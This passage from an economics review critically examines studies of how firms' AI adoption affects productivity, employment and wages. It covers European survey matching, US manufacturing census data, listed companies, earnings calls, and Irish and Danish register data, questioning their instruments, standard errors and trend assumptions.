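An appendix table allows a rough guess. European firms with a monitoring system were 11.1 points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms, and innovators were 5.8 points more likely, so firms with both led firms with neither by about 17 points. If European firms with AI-using lookalikes had the same lead in AI use over the rest, dividing 4.1% by 0.17 would give a 24% gain in sales per employee. A majority vote of five firms is a noisy guide, so the true lead may be smaller, which would make the implied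 gain even larger. It's hard to believe that using AI in part of the business raised sales per employee by a quarter. More likely, firms resembling American adopters are also more productive for other reasons.

The estimates without controls point the same way. The productivity gap based on the lookalikes' answers and the one based on European firms' own answers are nearly equal, at 15.6% and 16.2%. The lookalikes' answers only roughly track a European firm's own AI use, so the first gap should be much smaller if AI use were all that connected those answers to the firm's productivity.

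Adding innovation and monitoring to the controls would be a natural check, but it would leave little variation from which to estimate an effect. Once the regression controls for all the traits that decide the match, two European firms can have different American matches mainly through chance or quirks of the scoring. The method relies on differences in those traits to produce an estimate, and it can't separate their direct effect from that of AI. Closer matches don't solve this, because the more the American firms resemble the European one, the more closely their answers reflect its traits.

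European firms seem to pay more attention to rivals at home than to firms abroad, which weakens one possible defense of the method, that American firms lead and European firms copy them. In a survey experiment by Baumann and colleagues, euro-area firms planned more AI investment when they expected more domestic peers to invest. A one-point rise in that expected share raised a firm's own expected investment rate by 0.57 points, while expectations about foreign peers had no significant effect. This supports the claim that American adoption is independent of Europe, but it leaves shared traits as the main link between American adoption and a particular European firm's. One of those traits is how a firm manages people, since Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that AI adoption is closely linked to personnel management practices, both within and across countries.

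There are few published objections to the method. Ropele and Tagliabracci, two economists at the Bank of Italy, cite the study's results without questioning the method. Some anonymous Slashdot readers did question it. One saw no reason why American adoption rates should reveal those of European firms, and doubted that the data could detect an effect as small as 4%. The first objection is too strong, because the same traits predict AI use in Europe and the United States, but the second has some merit.

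### How sure is the 4.1%?

The standard error of 1.9 points gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 7.8%. Aldasoro and colleagues mark the estimate with three stars, for significance at the 1% level, but with this standard error it is significant only at the 5% level.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. To get the standard error, the researchers redrew the American firms at random 500 times, matched them again each time and recorded how much the estimate moved. They kept the European firms the same, so the 1.9 points reflect the small American sample but not chance in which European firms answered the survey. An appendix table gives a conventional standard error for the same regression, 1.5 points, which reflects chance in the European sample. If the two sources of error are independent, they combine to √(1.9² + 1.5²), or about 2.4 points, and the interval runs from about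 −0.6% to 8.8%, which includes zero.

The estimates of 2.8% and 4.1% are hard to tell apart, because the 1.3-point difference between them is smaller than the standard error of the 4.1% estimate alone. They also come from different samples, since about 5,400 observations drop out when the researchers switch to the American answers.

Aldasoro and colleagues treat the increase as real. They suggest that the firms choosing AI are not always the productive ones, so the firms' own answers understate its benefit. This can happen, as with the German firms that adopted AI when new competitors threatened them. But Aldasoro and colleagues offer no direct evidence that struggling firms in their sample adopted AI more often.

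Chance, the change of sample and the direct effects of innovation and management are all more plausible reasons for this increase than survey error. Economists often argue that managers misreport AI use, which pulls the ordinary estimate towards zero, and that a good instrument corrects this. But the correction comes from dividing by the instrument's effect on adoption, which wasn't done here. Without the division, an inaccurate stand-in for adoption should make the estimate smaller.

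The estimate does stay positive with different sets of constants for country, sector and year. It ranges from 3.3% to 7.6%, and three of the five versions fall between 4.0% and 4.2%. The version that ignores differences between countries gives the highest estimate. The result therefore doesn't depend on one specification, but every version uses the same lookalikes and so has the same weakness.

Sales per employee is also an imperfect measure of productivity. A firm that starts buying parts it used to make needs fewer workers for the same sales, but it also produces less itself. Value added avoids this problem by subtracting bought-in goods and services. The estimated gain in value added per employee is 3.4%, with a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from just below zero to about 7%. The researchers call this result significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level.

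### Gains by firm size

The estimates differ a lot between small and large firms:

| Employees | Estimated gain | 95% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | −5.9% | −19% to +7% | 3,761 |
| 10 to 49 | −4.1% | −13% to +5% | 7,859 |
| 50 to 249 | 4.0% | −1% to +9% | 11,256 |
| 250 or more | 7.9% | +3% to +13% | 6,340 |

Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that medium and large firms get most of the benefit, because they can spread the cost of installing AI and already have the data and technical staff it needs. In their table, only the largest group's gain is clearly above zero. The difference between the largest firms and those with 10 to 49 employees is probably not due to chance, but the table doesn't show whether medium firms gain less than large ones. Its intervals again leave out the uncertainty from the American sample.

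The size pattern also means that the headline 4% mainly describes firms with at least 50 employees. The four estimates average about 1.4% when weighted by number of observations. They average 4.2%, close to the headline, only when the more precise estimates get more weight, as they do in a single regression on all firms. The survey heavily overrepresents firms with at least 50 employees, while most European businesses have fewer than ten. The study provides no evidence of a gain for a typical small firm.

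AI may well help large firms more, but monitoring systems and new products might also be worth more in a large firm, where the owner can't watch everything in person. If so, they would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect.

The gain from AI seems to depend on other spending too. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that it is 2.4 points higher for each extra 1% of a firm's assets invested each year in software and data, and 5.9 points higher for each extra 1% invested in training. The training estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 11. Firms also choose how much to train their staff, and those that expect the most from AI have the most reason to train them.

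### Jobs, wages and capital

Adopters employ 7.9% more people than comparable non-adopters when the researchers use the firms' own answers, and 1.2% fewer when they use American firms' answers. The second difference is not statistically significant, with a confidence interval of about −3% to +1%. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that AI has not reduced employment in the short run.

The test is weak. The regression includes a constant for each of the four size groups, which are defined by number of employees. A firm that cuts its staff from 260 to 240 moves from the large group to the medium one, where it is bigger than average. The comparison therefore hides some of the employment changes it is meant to detect. The researchers also don't follow firms over time, so they compare the headcounts of different firms instead of observing hiring or dismissals. Researchers did find that employment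 fell at Danish firms that adopted AI when they compared each firm with its own past.

Average wages are 3.3% higher at firms with AI-using lookalikes, which Aldasoro and colleagues take as a sign that employees have shared in the gains. But innovative, well-managed firms may pay more whether or not they use AI, so this result has the same weakness as the productivity result.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to "capital deepening", which normally means an increase in capital per worker. They infer it from higher sales per employee and unchanged employment, but a firm that works more efficiently would show the same combination. Their regression also controls for the previous year's total assets, which removes much of the effect of any increase in capital. Adopters invested about 65% more per employee than non-adopters, but fixed assets grew by an average of 13% a year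 in both groups.

Ropele and Tagliabracci reached similar conclusions about Italy with a different method. They linked a 2024 survey of firms with at least 50 employees to company accounts and social security records, and used difference-in-differences. Labour productivity and profitability rose at firms that adopted AI. Total employment did not change detectably, but the number of white-collar employees rose and the number of blue-collar employees fell. The survey question defined AI loosely, giving cloud computing and robotics as examples, so the fall in blue-collar jobs could be due more to robots than to software.

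## US manufacturers and listed companies followed over time

The European survey compared different firms in the same year. American researchers have followed plants and companies for up to fifteen years, which should make it easier to separate AI's effect from the lead that adopters already had. Their results still conflict. Among manufacturers, adopters have a 10% lead, but correcting for selection gives an estimated loss from AI. Listed companies that hired AI specialists in the 2010s grew faster without becoming more productive, but studies with newer data or other measures find productivity gains of several percent.

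### Manufacturers in the Census surveys

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to add AI questions to a compulsory survey of American factories. Plant managers reported whether their plant used AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, in six functions, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether it used particular technologies, such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index, and they estimate the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on it.

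Their sample of about 28,500 plants shows how much of the raw lead comes from other differences:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Value added with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Use of other data-analysis software | 10% higher |
| Also spending on computers and cloud services | 8% higher |
| Also size, industry, energy use and belonging to a multi-plant firm | 0.6% higher, not significant |
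| Also management practices, skills, unions and type of production | 0.4% lower, not significant |
| Also plant age and capital stock | 1.3% lower |
| The same, with an instrument for AI use | 44% lower |

Most of the lead disappears when plants are compared with others of the same size in the same industry. The last two rows also hold capital fixed, so they measure total factor productivity. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI. The jump from 1.3% to 44% is therefore hard to attribute to removing a lead that adopters already had.

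### How a loss of 1% becomes a loss of 44%

The instrument comes from a question asking plants what held back their AI use. About 43% cited cost, 28% said they had no use for AI and 12% cited lack of expertise. McElheran and colleagues compare plants that did not cite lack of expertise with those that did. Most plant managers had held their jobs for over five years, so their employers are unlikely to have hired them for AI skills. The researchers therefore assume that having these skills is unrelated to how well the plant makes its products, after controlling for management practices and the share of staff with degrees.

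Plants that did not name lack of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their value added per worker was 0.064 lower in logarithms, or about 6%. The instrument attributes the whole productivity gap to the small difference in AI use:

−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

In percentages, that is a 54% fall in labour productivity. Holding capital fixed as well gives the 44% fall in the table, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 65%. Dividing by 0.083 multiplies the gap by twelve, so a 1% productivity difference caused by something else would appear as an AI effect of about 12%.

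McElheran and colleagues interpret the 44% loss as the complier effect, not the loss for a typical adopter. It applies to plants that would use AI heavily only if they felt no shortage of skills, about 3% of the sample. These plants are more likely than average to belong to a multi-plant firm and to spend heavily on cloud services, but much less likely to keep most of their information in digital form, so they may have had poor data to train AI on. Plants that expected large gains would have hired people with the skills they lacked, so the instrument leaves them out.

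The researchers also point out that errors in measuring AI use bias the ordinary estimate towards zero. This can't explain much of the difference, because about 98% of the variation in the index would have to be noise for measurement error alone to shrink a 44% loss to 1.3%.

Answers to the barriers question may also reflect more than a plant's AI skills. The shares for each answer add up to almost exactly 100%, so each plant seems to count under one main barrier. A manager who names expertise has probably found a use for AI and thinks the plant could afford it. Such plants may be better run than those that see no use for AI or can't pay for it. They would then be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, and the division would turn that modest lead into an enormous estimated loss for the other plants. McElheran and colleagues test for the opposite problem, that plants lacking AI expertise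 are badly run, and correctly conclude that the gap has the wrong sign for that explanation.

The answer "AI is widely used" also weakens the instrument. The 5.5% of plants that gave it count as not lacking expertise, and they score about 0.6 standard deviations higher on the index. On a rough calculation, they account for almost half of the difference in AI use on which the instrument depends. The instrument therefore partly measures AI use itself, although it is meant to capture variation that plants did not choose. As a check, McElheran and colleagues used this answer alone as the instrument and estimated a labour productivity gain of 7%, which is not significant. The instrument based on lacking expertise, another answer to the same question, gave an estimate of −54%.

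The best defence offered for the instrument uses plants where it has no effect on AI use, namely job shops, which make small batches to order, and plants owned by single-plant firms. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI, it should be unrelated to productivity at these plants. The productivity gaps are small, at about 2% and 1%, and neither is significant. But the margins of error are about 6 points either way, so a gap as large as the one in the full sample is still possible.

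An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, published as a Census Bureau working paper, presented "causal evidence" in its abstract. The December 2025 version drops the word "causal" from the abstract and describes the instrument in the text as part of a "collage of evidence".

The more convincing evidence of a loss comes from a separate dataset of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. McElheran and colleagues assume that no firm used AI in 2012 and compare changes over the five years. With inputs held fixed, a firm with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had 1.9% lower value added than its own past and other firms' growth would predict. Two dates are too few to show whether adopters were already falling behind before 2012, but the estimate doesn't rely on the barriers question and is close to the 1.3% loss in the 2021 plants. A short-run loss of 1% or 2%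 is therefore plausible, while the 44% estimate depends on the instrument.

### The J-curve

McElheran and colleagues explain these losses with the productivity J-curve, in which productivity first falls and then rises above its starting point. In the original version, much of the fall is a measurement problem. Suppose a factory with 100 workers moves ten of them to cleaning data and redesigning the production line. Sales per worker drop by about 10%, although the ten are building something valuable that the accounts don't count as output. Once the new line works, output rises, but the accounts don't count the redesign as an input, so measured productivity growth is too low at first and too high later. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes earlier examples. Steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity statistics, and the first 25 years after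 the invention of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine were a productivity slump.

McElheran and colleagues argue that the losses in the American factories were real. Using the same instrument, they find that AI increased stocks of half-finished goods and the number of industrial robots, and reduced employment. They also find that older plants gave up management practices that had worked, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. A plant with an AI scheduling system may stop using a whiteboard where workers note problems because it looks redundant, and then lose what the workers knew.

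The evidence for this mechanism has several weaknesses. In plants at least 25 years old, the estimated fall in total factor productivity is 68%, and the researchers attribute roughly half of it to the lost management practices. They get this share by comparing 32% with 68%, but percentage losses this large can't be added together. Logarithms can, and in logarithms the share is about a third. The 2021 survey also covers only one point in time, so it compares practices at different plants and doesn't show any plant giving them up. If plants that named lack of expertise were better run, they would have better practices and more staff, and the same results would follow without any effect of AI. The link with robots is partly built in, because the index includes AI-enabled robots.

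The recovery comes from firms that already used AI in 2017. Over the next four years, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in labour productivity. These figures seem inconsistent, since employment growing faster than sales would lower sales per worker. The inconsistency may arise because each regression controls for a different starting value, but it makes the 0.3% estimate seem less reliable.

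The gain is also small compared with the loss. If adopters lost 1.9% by 2017 and regained 0.3% in four years, they would need more than twenty years at that rate to get back to where they would have been without adopting AI. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* calls the decline "temporary", which may prove right, but the average firm in these data had not recovered by 2021.

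Selection could produce part of the rising part of the J. The growth estimates cover only firms that survived until 2021, and they don't use an instrument or compare each firm with its own earlier growth. McElheran and colleagues expect some upward bias to remain. The falling part of the J comes from more heavily corrected estimates, so some of the J shape may come from the change of method. The researchers also don't know what year any firm adopted AI.

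In the 2012 to 2017 data, the estimates imply a gain from AI for firms younger than about 13 years and a loss for older ones. A five-year-old firm with one standard deviation more AI gained about 3%, and a 25-year-old firm lost about 2%. Young firms have fewer routines to disrupt, though they are also more likely to be growing quickly when they adopt AI. Firms whose strategy was to enter new markets lost less than others.

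A J-curve is hard to disprove because supporters can attribute a fall in productivity to its early part and a rise to its later part. Testing for one requires knowing when each firm adopted AI and tracking its results for several years afterwards.

### Companies that hired AI specialists

The research on listed companies measures a different kind of adoption. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, count employees with AI skills. To find out which skills are specific to AI, they used 180 million job advertisements and calculated, for each skill, the share of advertisements asking for it that also mentioned AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing. The share is 90% for TensorFlow, a machine-learning program, and 0.3% for Microsoft Office. They then searched 535 million online CVs for the most AI-specific skills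 and calculated what share of each company's staff had an AI job in each year.

Among 1,052 listed American companies outside the technology sector, those where this share rose by one standard deviation more than average from 2010 to 2018 had about 19.5% more sales growth and 18.1% more employment growth over the same years. The interval for sales runs from about 6% to 33%. All of the extra growth was among medium and large companies, with none in the smallest third.

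Since sales and employment grew almost equally, sales per worker barely changed. Babina and colleagues also found no change in total factor productivity. Companies that hired AI specialists registered more trademarks and more patents on products, but no more patents on production methods. The researchers conclude that AI helped companies develop new products, and that making these products took more people and capital. They warn that companies should not expect to gain 2% in annual sales just by hiring AI staff.

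Some of this growth may have come at the expense of rivals, as with the online shops. Babina and colleagues found that industries that invested more in AI also grew more in total, but their data for this check covered only listed companies, so it would miss losses among private ones.

The growth result also held when they used the instrument from their 2021 paper, companies' earlier hiring links to universities strong in AI research. Companies with such links had not been growing faster before 2010. The results did not depend on the universities' ranking or their strength in general computer science, which partly addresses the concern that linked companies simply hired better programmers.

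Year-by-year estimates support the same conclusion. Companies that increased their AI staff had not been growing faster than others beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead two or three years later. Comparing earlier growth would miss companies that hired specialists because they were planning an expansion, since the expansion would also begin after the hiring.

#### The same approach with data to 2024

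These results describe AI before large language models, and newer data change the conclusion about productivity. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, find that AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade. According to their figures, reported by Long (2026) in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, companies whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more between 2018 and 2024 had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 more in total factor productivity, or about one point a year.

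If both figures come from the same sales and the same companies, total factor productivity can rise faster than sales per worker only if capital per worker falls. So these gains don't look like the capital deepening (growth in capital per worker) that Aldasoro and colleagues inferred from their European estimate.

Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge in a company's own systems, data and ways of working. An employee creates it by, for example, building a system that records how the company prices its contracts. Long reports that 58% of AI jobs involve this kind of work, against 31% of other jobs. According to Babina, the gains came mainly from these jobs, built up over several years, and were largest at companies that started with little organisation capital. Those companies had more room to catch up, so part of this difference might have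 appeared without AI.

The paper's checks address several other explanations, including acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and the pandemic, but they can't rule out that companies hired specialists because they expected good years ahead.

### Companies that installed AI software

Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, count a company as adopting AI when any of its sites first installs an AI product, such as TensorFlow or Microsoft's machine-learning service. Their sample is 2,600 listed American companies that filed at least one patent between 2011 and 2021, of which 518 adopted AI. They compare each year's adopters with companies that had not yet adopted. Total factor productivity rose by 8% to 9% in the three years after adoption, while employment and capital did not change significantly.

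Acharya and colleagues check their patent and citation results more thoroughly than most studies in the field do, using a reweighted comparison group, an instrument and a placebo test. But their productivity estimate comes from the staggered comparison alone.

The basic comparison shows a 14% rise in patents in the year after adoption. **Entropy balancing** weights non-adopters so that, as a group, they match the adopters in size, cash and market valuation. With this weighting, the rise in patents stays at about 14%, but the effect on citations falls by around half.

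The instrument is the set of university links that Babina and colleagues used. A company's links are fixed, so Acharya and colleagues could no longer compare each company with its own past and instead compared companies within the same industry. The coefficient for patents rose from 0.13, which in this type of regression means 14% more patents, to 6.1, which means about 450 times as many. They describe the result as robust because the sign stayed the same. A more likely explanation is that companies with close ties to leading universities file far more patents whether or not they install AI.

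Acharya and colleagues ran a placebo test by assigning invented adoption dates to randomly chosen companies that never adopted AI. The estimated effect should have been close to zero, but it was a significant 19% fall in patents. A single random draw can produce this by chance, and repeating the draw several hundred times would show how often that happens. Even an estimate of zero would provide little evidence about selection, because the placebo dates were assigned, while real adopters choose when to start.

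The 8% to 9% gain could also reflect which industries adopted AI. Computer software accounted for 101 of the 518 adopters, more than any other industry. The basic comparison adjusts for events that affect all companies in a year, but not for events that affect only one industry. If software companies became more profitable during the 2010s for other reasons, the estimated gain from AI would include part of that increase. Leaving out technology companies did not remove the rise in patents, but Acharya and colleagues don't show the same test for productivity.

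### What executives tell investors

Earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with investors, provide another way to date adoption. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, collected 340,361 calls by listed companies around the world. They used a language model to classify every sentence that mentioned AI by whether the company was using or investing in it, or only talking about it. The model's labels matched human labels on 87% of 500 test sentences. A company counts as an adopter once it has reported using AI in two consecutive quarters.

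Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never met this standard. On average, adopters' revenue per employee did not change relative to the matched companies, but the average conceals a change over time:

| Yearly growth of adopters relative to matched companies | Before October 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.3 points lower, not significant | 0.7 points lower |
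| Revenue | 1.8 points lower | 0.7 points higher, not significant |
| Revenue per employee | 1.4 points lower | 1.6 points higher, marginally significant |

ChatGPT came out in the last quarter of 2022. Rice and Guerrini interpret the earlier figures as the downward part of a J-curve and the later ones as the first signs of an upturn, with AI also starting to replace labour.

Splitting the data by period doesn't show whether companies improved because the tools got better or because more time had passed since adoption. A company that adopted in early 2020 contributes its first eleven quarters to the earlier period and its next two to the later one, where it is grouped with companies that adopted only after ChatGPT. Better tools would help both groups from late 2022, while a J-curve would help the earlier adopters first. Estimating the two groups separately would show which explanation fits.

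Executives also choose what to tell investors, and a company that is cutting staff has good reason to say that AI will do the work. Its slower employment growth would then come from a decision it had already made. Adopters' employment had tracked that of the matched companies before adoption, so a long decline is unlikely to be the cause. But the comparison would miss a restructuring plan that started in the same quarter as adoption, which Rice and Guerrini acknowledge as a limitation. Much of the revenue loss over the whole period also came from American technology companies, and without them it is not statistically significant.

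### Why the answers differ

| Study | Businesses | Evidence of AI use | Years | Productivity with more AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues, plants | 28,500 US plants | Managers' survey answers | 2021 | 1.3% lower with controls, 44% lower with the instrument |
| McElheran and colleagues, firms | 55,000 US manufacturers | Survey answers | 2012–2017 | 1.9% lower |
| Babina and colleagues (2024) | 1,052 listed US companies outside technology | Share of staff in AI jobs | 2010–2018 | No change |
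| Babina, He and Jiang | Listed US companies | Share of staff in AI jobs | 2018–2024 | 7.5 points more growth |
| Acharya and colleagues | 2,600 listed US companies with patents | AI software installed | 2011–2021 | 8% to 9% higher |
| Rice and Guerrini | 1,296 listed adopters worldwide | Earnings calls | 2010–2025 | Growth 1.4 points a year lower, then 1.6 higher |

The sizes of these estimates are not directly comparable. A standard deviation in a survey index is a different amount of AI from a standard deviation in the share of specialists, and Acharya and colleagues estimate the effect of having any AI software. But differences in units can't explain why some estimates show gains and others show losses.

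The period studied explains much of the difference in results. The two studies by Babina and co-authors offer the clearest comparison because they measure AI in much the same way at the same kind of company, and they find a productivity gain only after 2018. Rice and Guerrini find a similar shift a few years later, using an unrelated measure. Acharya and colleagues are the exception, finding large gains before 2021, though the software boom of the 2010s might account for some of them.

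The improvement at this time may reflect a J-curve, with companies now benefiting from investments they made in the 2010s, or newer AI may be more useful. If a J-curve is the reason, the companies that invested most before 2018 should have gained most afterwards, even if they hired few specialists later. If better technology is the reason, recent investment should matter more. The records on AI staff run from 2010 to 2024 and could distinguish between the two explanations.

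The kind of AI matters as well. A factory that installs machine vision has to change a physical process, and a mistake can stop the line. A retailer that hires data scientists to design new services can leave its existing business alone while they work. The studies also identify adopters differently, so a factory whose manager reports using AI may not count as an adopter in a study that relies on its parent company's staff records.

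The instruments also capture effects on different businesses. McElheran and colleagues' estimate applies to about 3% of plants. Most of these plants had few digital records, and their AI use depended on whether they felt short of skills. The university links raise adoption at companies that already recruited from strong research universities. Under selection on gains, losses in the first group and growth in the second could both be real, and an average firm might resemble neither group.

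The remaining possible explanation is weak instruments. By the usual rule of thumb, an instrument is weak if its F-statistic, which measures how reliably it predicts adoption, is below 10. The F-statistic is about 23 for all of McElheran and colleagues' plants, but just under 10 for the older plants, where the estimated losses are largest. The university links used by Acharya and colleagues also pass, at about 22, yet the resulting estimate is still 450 times as many patents. Passing the test means the instrument's link with adoption is unlikely to be due to chance, but the link may still be small, and the instrument may affect the outcome in ways other than through AI. When an instrument changes adoption only slightly, even a small effect through another route can overwhelm the true effect in the estimate.

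For this reason, the estimates without instruments deserve more weight here than usual. Before 2018 they range from a 2% loss to no change, except for the gain found by Acharya and colleagues. The later gains of about one point a year are more promising, but they come from large companies that employ their own AI specialists, and no study in this group shows similar gains at firms that only buy the tools.

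## Danish and Irish firms measured against their own past

McElheran and colleagues could not tell when American factories had adopted AI, and Aldasoro and colleagues never compared a European firm with itself before adoption. Statistical offices can help with both problems because their registers cover wages, staff numbers and accounts for most firms over many years, and they can link these records to firms' survey answers about AI. Researchers can then estimate a firm's trend before it adopted AI and measure how far the firm later departs from that trend.

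Measuring firms against their own past removes steady differences in size or growth between adopters and other firms, but not temporary ones, such as a burst of growth just before adoption.

### Irish firms, year by year

Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, used Irish firm data from 2013 to 2024. They combined matching with local projections, a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the effect separately for each year after adoption. In its usual form, the method estimates this equation for each number of years h:

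y_i,t+h − y_i,t−1 = β_h·AI_it + δ_t + ε_it

y is the logarithm of productivity, and AI_it is 1 if firm i adopts AI in year t and 0 if it has still not adopted it h years later. δ_t is a constant for each year, and ε_it is what the equation doesn't explain. For a firm that adopted in 2020, β₁ depends on its growth from 2019 to 2021, and β₂ on its growth from 2019 to 2022. Firms that already have AI never serve as the baseline, which avoids the distortion from staggered adoption.

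Siedschlag and Duran found that the average gains from AI were small, delayed and short-lived. A J-curve would explain the delay but not why the gains faded.

The gains could fade because the tools were older. The data end in 2024, so only firms that adopted by 2020 can be observed four years later, and they started with software that predates ChatGPT. Firms that adopted in 2023 contribute only to the estimates for the period soon after adoption. The later estimates also rely on comparison firms that have gone years without AI, and these may be unusual in other ways. Newer tools could therefore produce a lasting gain, but the Irish data can't show it yet.

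The gains were larger, came sooner and lasted longer for firms that used AI in marketing, business administration or computer security, and for firms that adopted tools to automate workflows or support decisions. These tools include robotic process automation, which can follow fixed rules without any AI. A firm also needs orderly procedures before it can automate them, so some of its gain may come from tidying them up. And when researchers split adopters by many purposes and technologies, a few groups will look better than the rest by chance.

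An earlier Irish study, *Does artificial intelligence enhance firm productivity?* (2024), had data only for 2020 and 2021, too short a period to see gains appear and then fade. It used differences in AI adoption between industries as an instrument, which assumes that these differences affect productivity only through AI use. That is a strong assumption, because industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, differ from construction or catering in many other ways that affect productivity.

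### Danish firms that first used AI in 2023

The Danish data are more detailed, but the main results concern employment, not productivity. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, links the official survey of firms' technology use to a register of every wage payment in the country. Statistics Denmark kept asking about AI when Eurostat dropped its questions in 2022, so the researchers can identify firms that first used AI in 2023.

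Early adopters matter here because employment adjusts slowly and fewer firms without AI remain for comparison. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) now reports 59%. Bonin and colleagues argue that firms still without AI in 2025 are no longer a credible baseline for new adopters.

For each firm, they fitted a straight line to monthly employment in 2021 and 2022 and extended it into the following years. In simplified form, the calculation is

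gap_it = y_it − (a_i + b_i·t)

effect_t = average gap among 2023 adopters − average gap among similar non-adopters

y_it is the logarithm of employment at firm i in month t, and a_i and b_i are the starting point and slope of that firm's own line. "Similar" means in the same detailed industry and the same month.

| 2023 adopters | Employment relative to their earlier path, compared with non-adopters |
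|---|---|
| All, after two years | 6% lower |
| All, late 2025 | 11% lower |
| Fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, late 2025 | About 15% lower |
| Larger firms, late 2025 | No significant change |
| Jobs most exposed to AI | About 25% lower |
| Other jobs | About 7% lower |

(Full-time equivalents count two half-time employees as one.)

Firms that adopted AI hired fewer people than before, but they did not lose more staff. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below its previous trend. Young, university-educated workers accounted for more of the decline than others, and wages did not change.

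A firm's employment can fall below its path while still growing. In *Prompting Change* (2026), slides that the same team presented in June, employment grew at both adopters and non-adopters, and the question was whether it grew less at adopters. The slides estimated that adopters' employment fell about 8% below its path over two years.

Monthly records were essential to the result. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis using the same firms' annual accounts, the confidence band ran from about −8% to +5%. A trend line fitted to 2021 and 2022 has 24 monthly points but only two annual ones, so one unusual year can tilt it badly. Most adoption studies use annual accounts and some use surveys, so a finding of no employment loss, like the EU survey's, is weak evidence against the Danish result.

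### Growth that was going to slow anyway

A firm may adopt AI after an unusually good spell. For example, it may have won a large contract and hired quickly, so that it now has both the money and the need for new software. Its growth will later return to normal with or without AI, but extending the trend from the good years assumes that the fast growth would have continued.

In this invented example, adopters grew 7% a year in 2021 and 2022, above their normal rate of 3%. Non-adopters always grow 3% a year, and AI has no effect on any firm.

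| Employment, January 2023 = 100 | January 2021 | January 2023 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 87.3 | 100 | 106.1 | 109.3 |
| Adopters' 2021–22 path, extended | 87.3 | 100 | 114.5 | 122.5 |
| Non-adopters | 94.3 | 100 | 106.1 | 109.3 |
| Adopters' gap from their path | 0 | 0 | −7.3% | −10.8% |

The example reproduces the central bank's result quite closely, including the steadily widening gap. For this bias to explain the whole 11%, adopters' growth in 2021 and 2022, measured relative to each group's normal rate, would have to have been about 4 percentage points a year higher than non-adopters'. For the smaller adopters, the difference would have to be between 5 and 6 points. That is a lot for an average over many firms, but a smaller difference could still explain part of the gap.

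Parallel trends before adoption usually offer reassurance, but they offer little here. Bonin and colleagues report that both groups followed their trend lines almost identically before 2023. The lines were fitted to those same months, so the firms could hardly depart from them on average. The check would reveal a slowdown that began during 2022, but not one that began afterwards.

Their main protection is the comparison with non-adopters in the same industry. If a whole industry hired heavily after the pandemic and then stopped, both groups fall below their earlier trends and the shared drop cancels out. In the June slides, the researchers also reweighted non-adopters to match adopters' earlier size, wage bill, hours and average wage, and the gap grew to about 14%. This makes it less likely that differences in size or pay explain the result. Earlier growth could still differ, because two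 firms with 50 staff and the same wage bill may have reached that size at very different speeds.

Evidence from elsewhere supports this concern. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that firms which adopted GitHub Copilot early were already hiring more workers each month before it launched. Comparing each firm with its own past would account for this difference if those firms always hire faster, but not if they were in a temporary burst of hiring.

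Some of the details fit both explanations. Small firms grow more erratically than large ones, so a burst of growth before adoption would distort their trend lines more. Firms also usually slow their growth by hiring less. If a firm hired many people in 2021 and 2022, its number of recent recruits would drop as soon as hiring returned to normal, because the earlier recruits would pass the two-year mark.

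The difference between occupations is harder to explain without AI. If growth were only returning to normal, jobs exposed to AI and other jobs should fall below their past growth trends by similar amounts, unless the earlier burst of hiring had been mostly in exposed jobs. That could have happened at firms that built up their software or marketing teams during the pandemic. But the hiring would need to have been very lopsided to produce a shortfall of 25% in exposed jobs and 7% in others.

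Bonin and colleagues also compared adopters and non-adopters at different points in the growth distribution. Among smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters did as well as the fastest-growing non-adopters, while adopters around the median did clearly worse. A few collapsing start-ups therefore can't account for the result. The estimates for the slowest-growing firms, which would probably include those with the most extreme earlier growth, are too imprecise to interpret.

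The Danish data would allow sharper tests. The wage records in the June slides go back to 2018, so researchers could use a longer baseline to check whether adopters' growth in 2021 and 2022 was unusual for them. They could also compare each adopter with non-adopters that had grown equally fast in those two years. Firms that first used AI in 2025 may provide the best test. If they were already falling below their 2021–22 growth paths in 2023 and 2024, AI can't have caused that shortfall.

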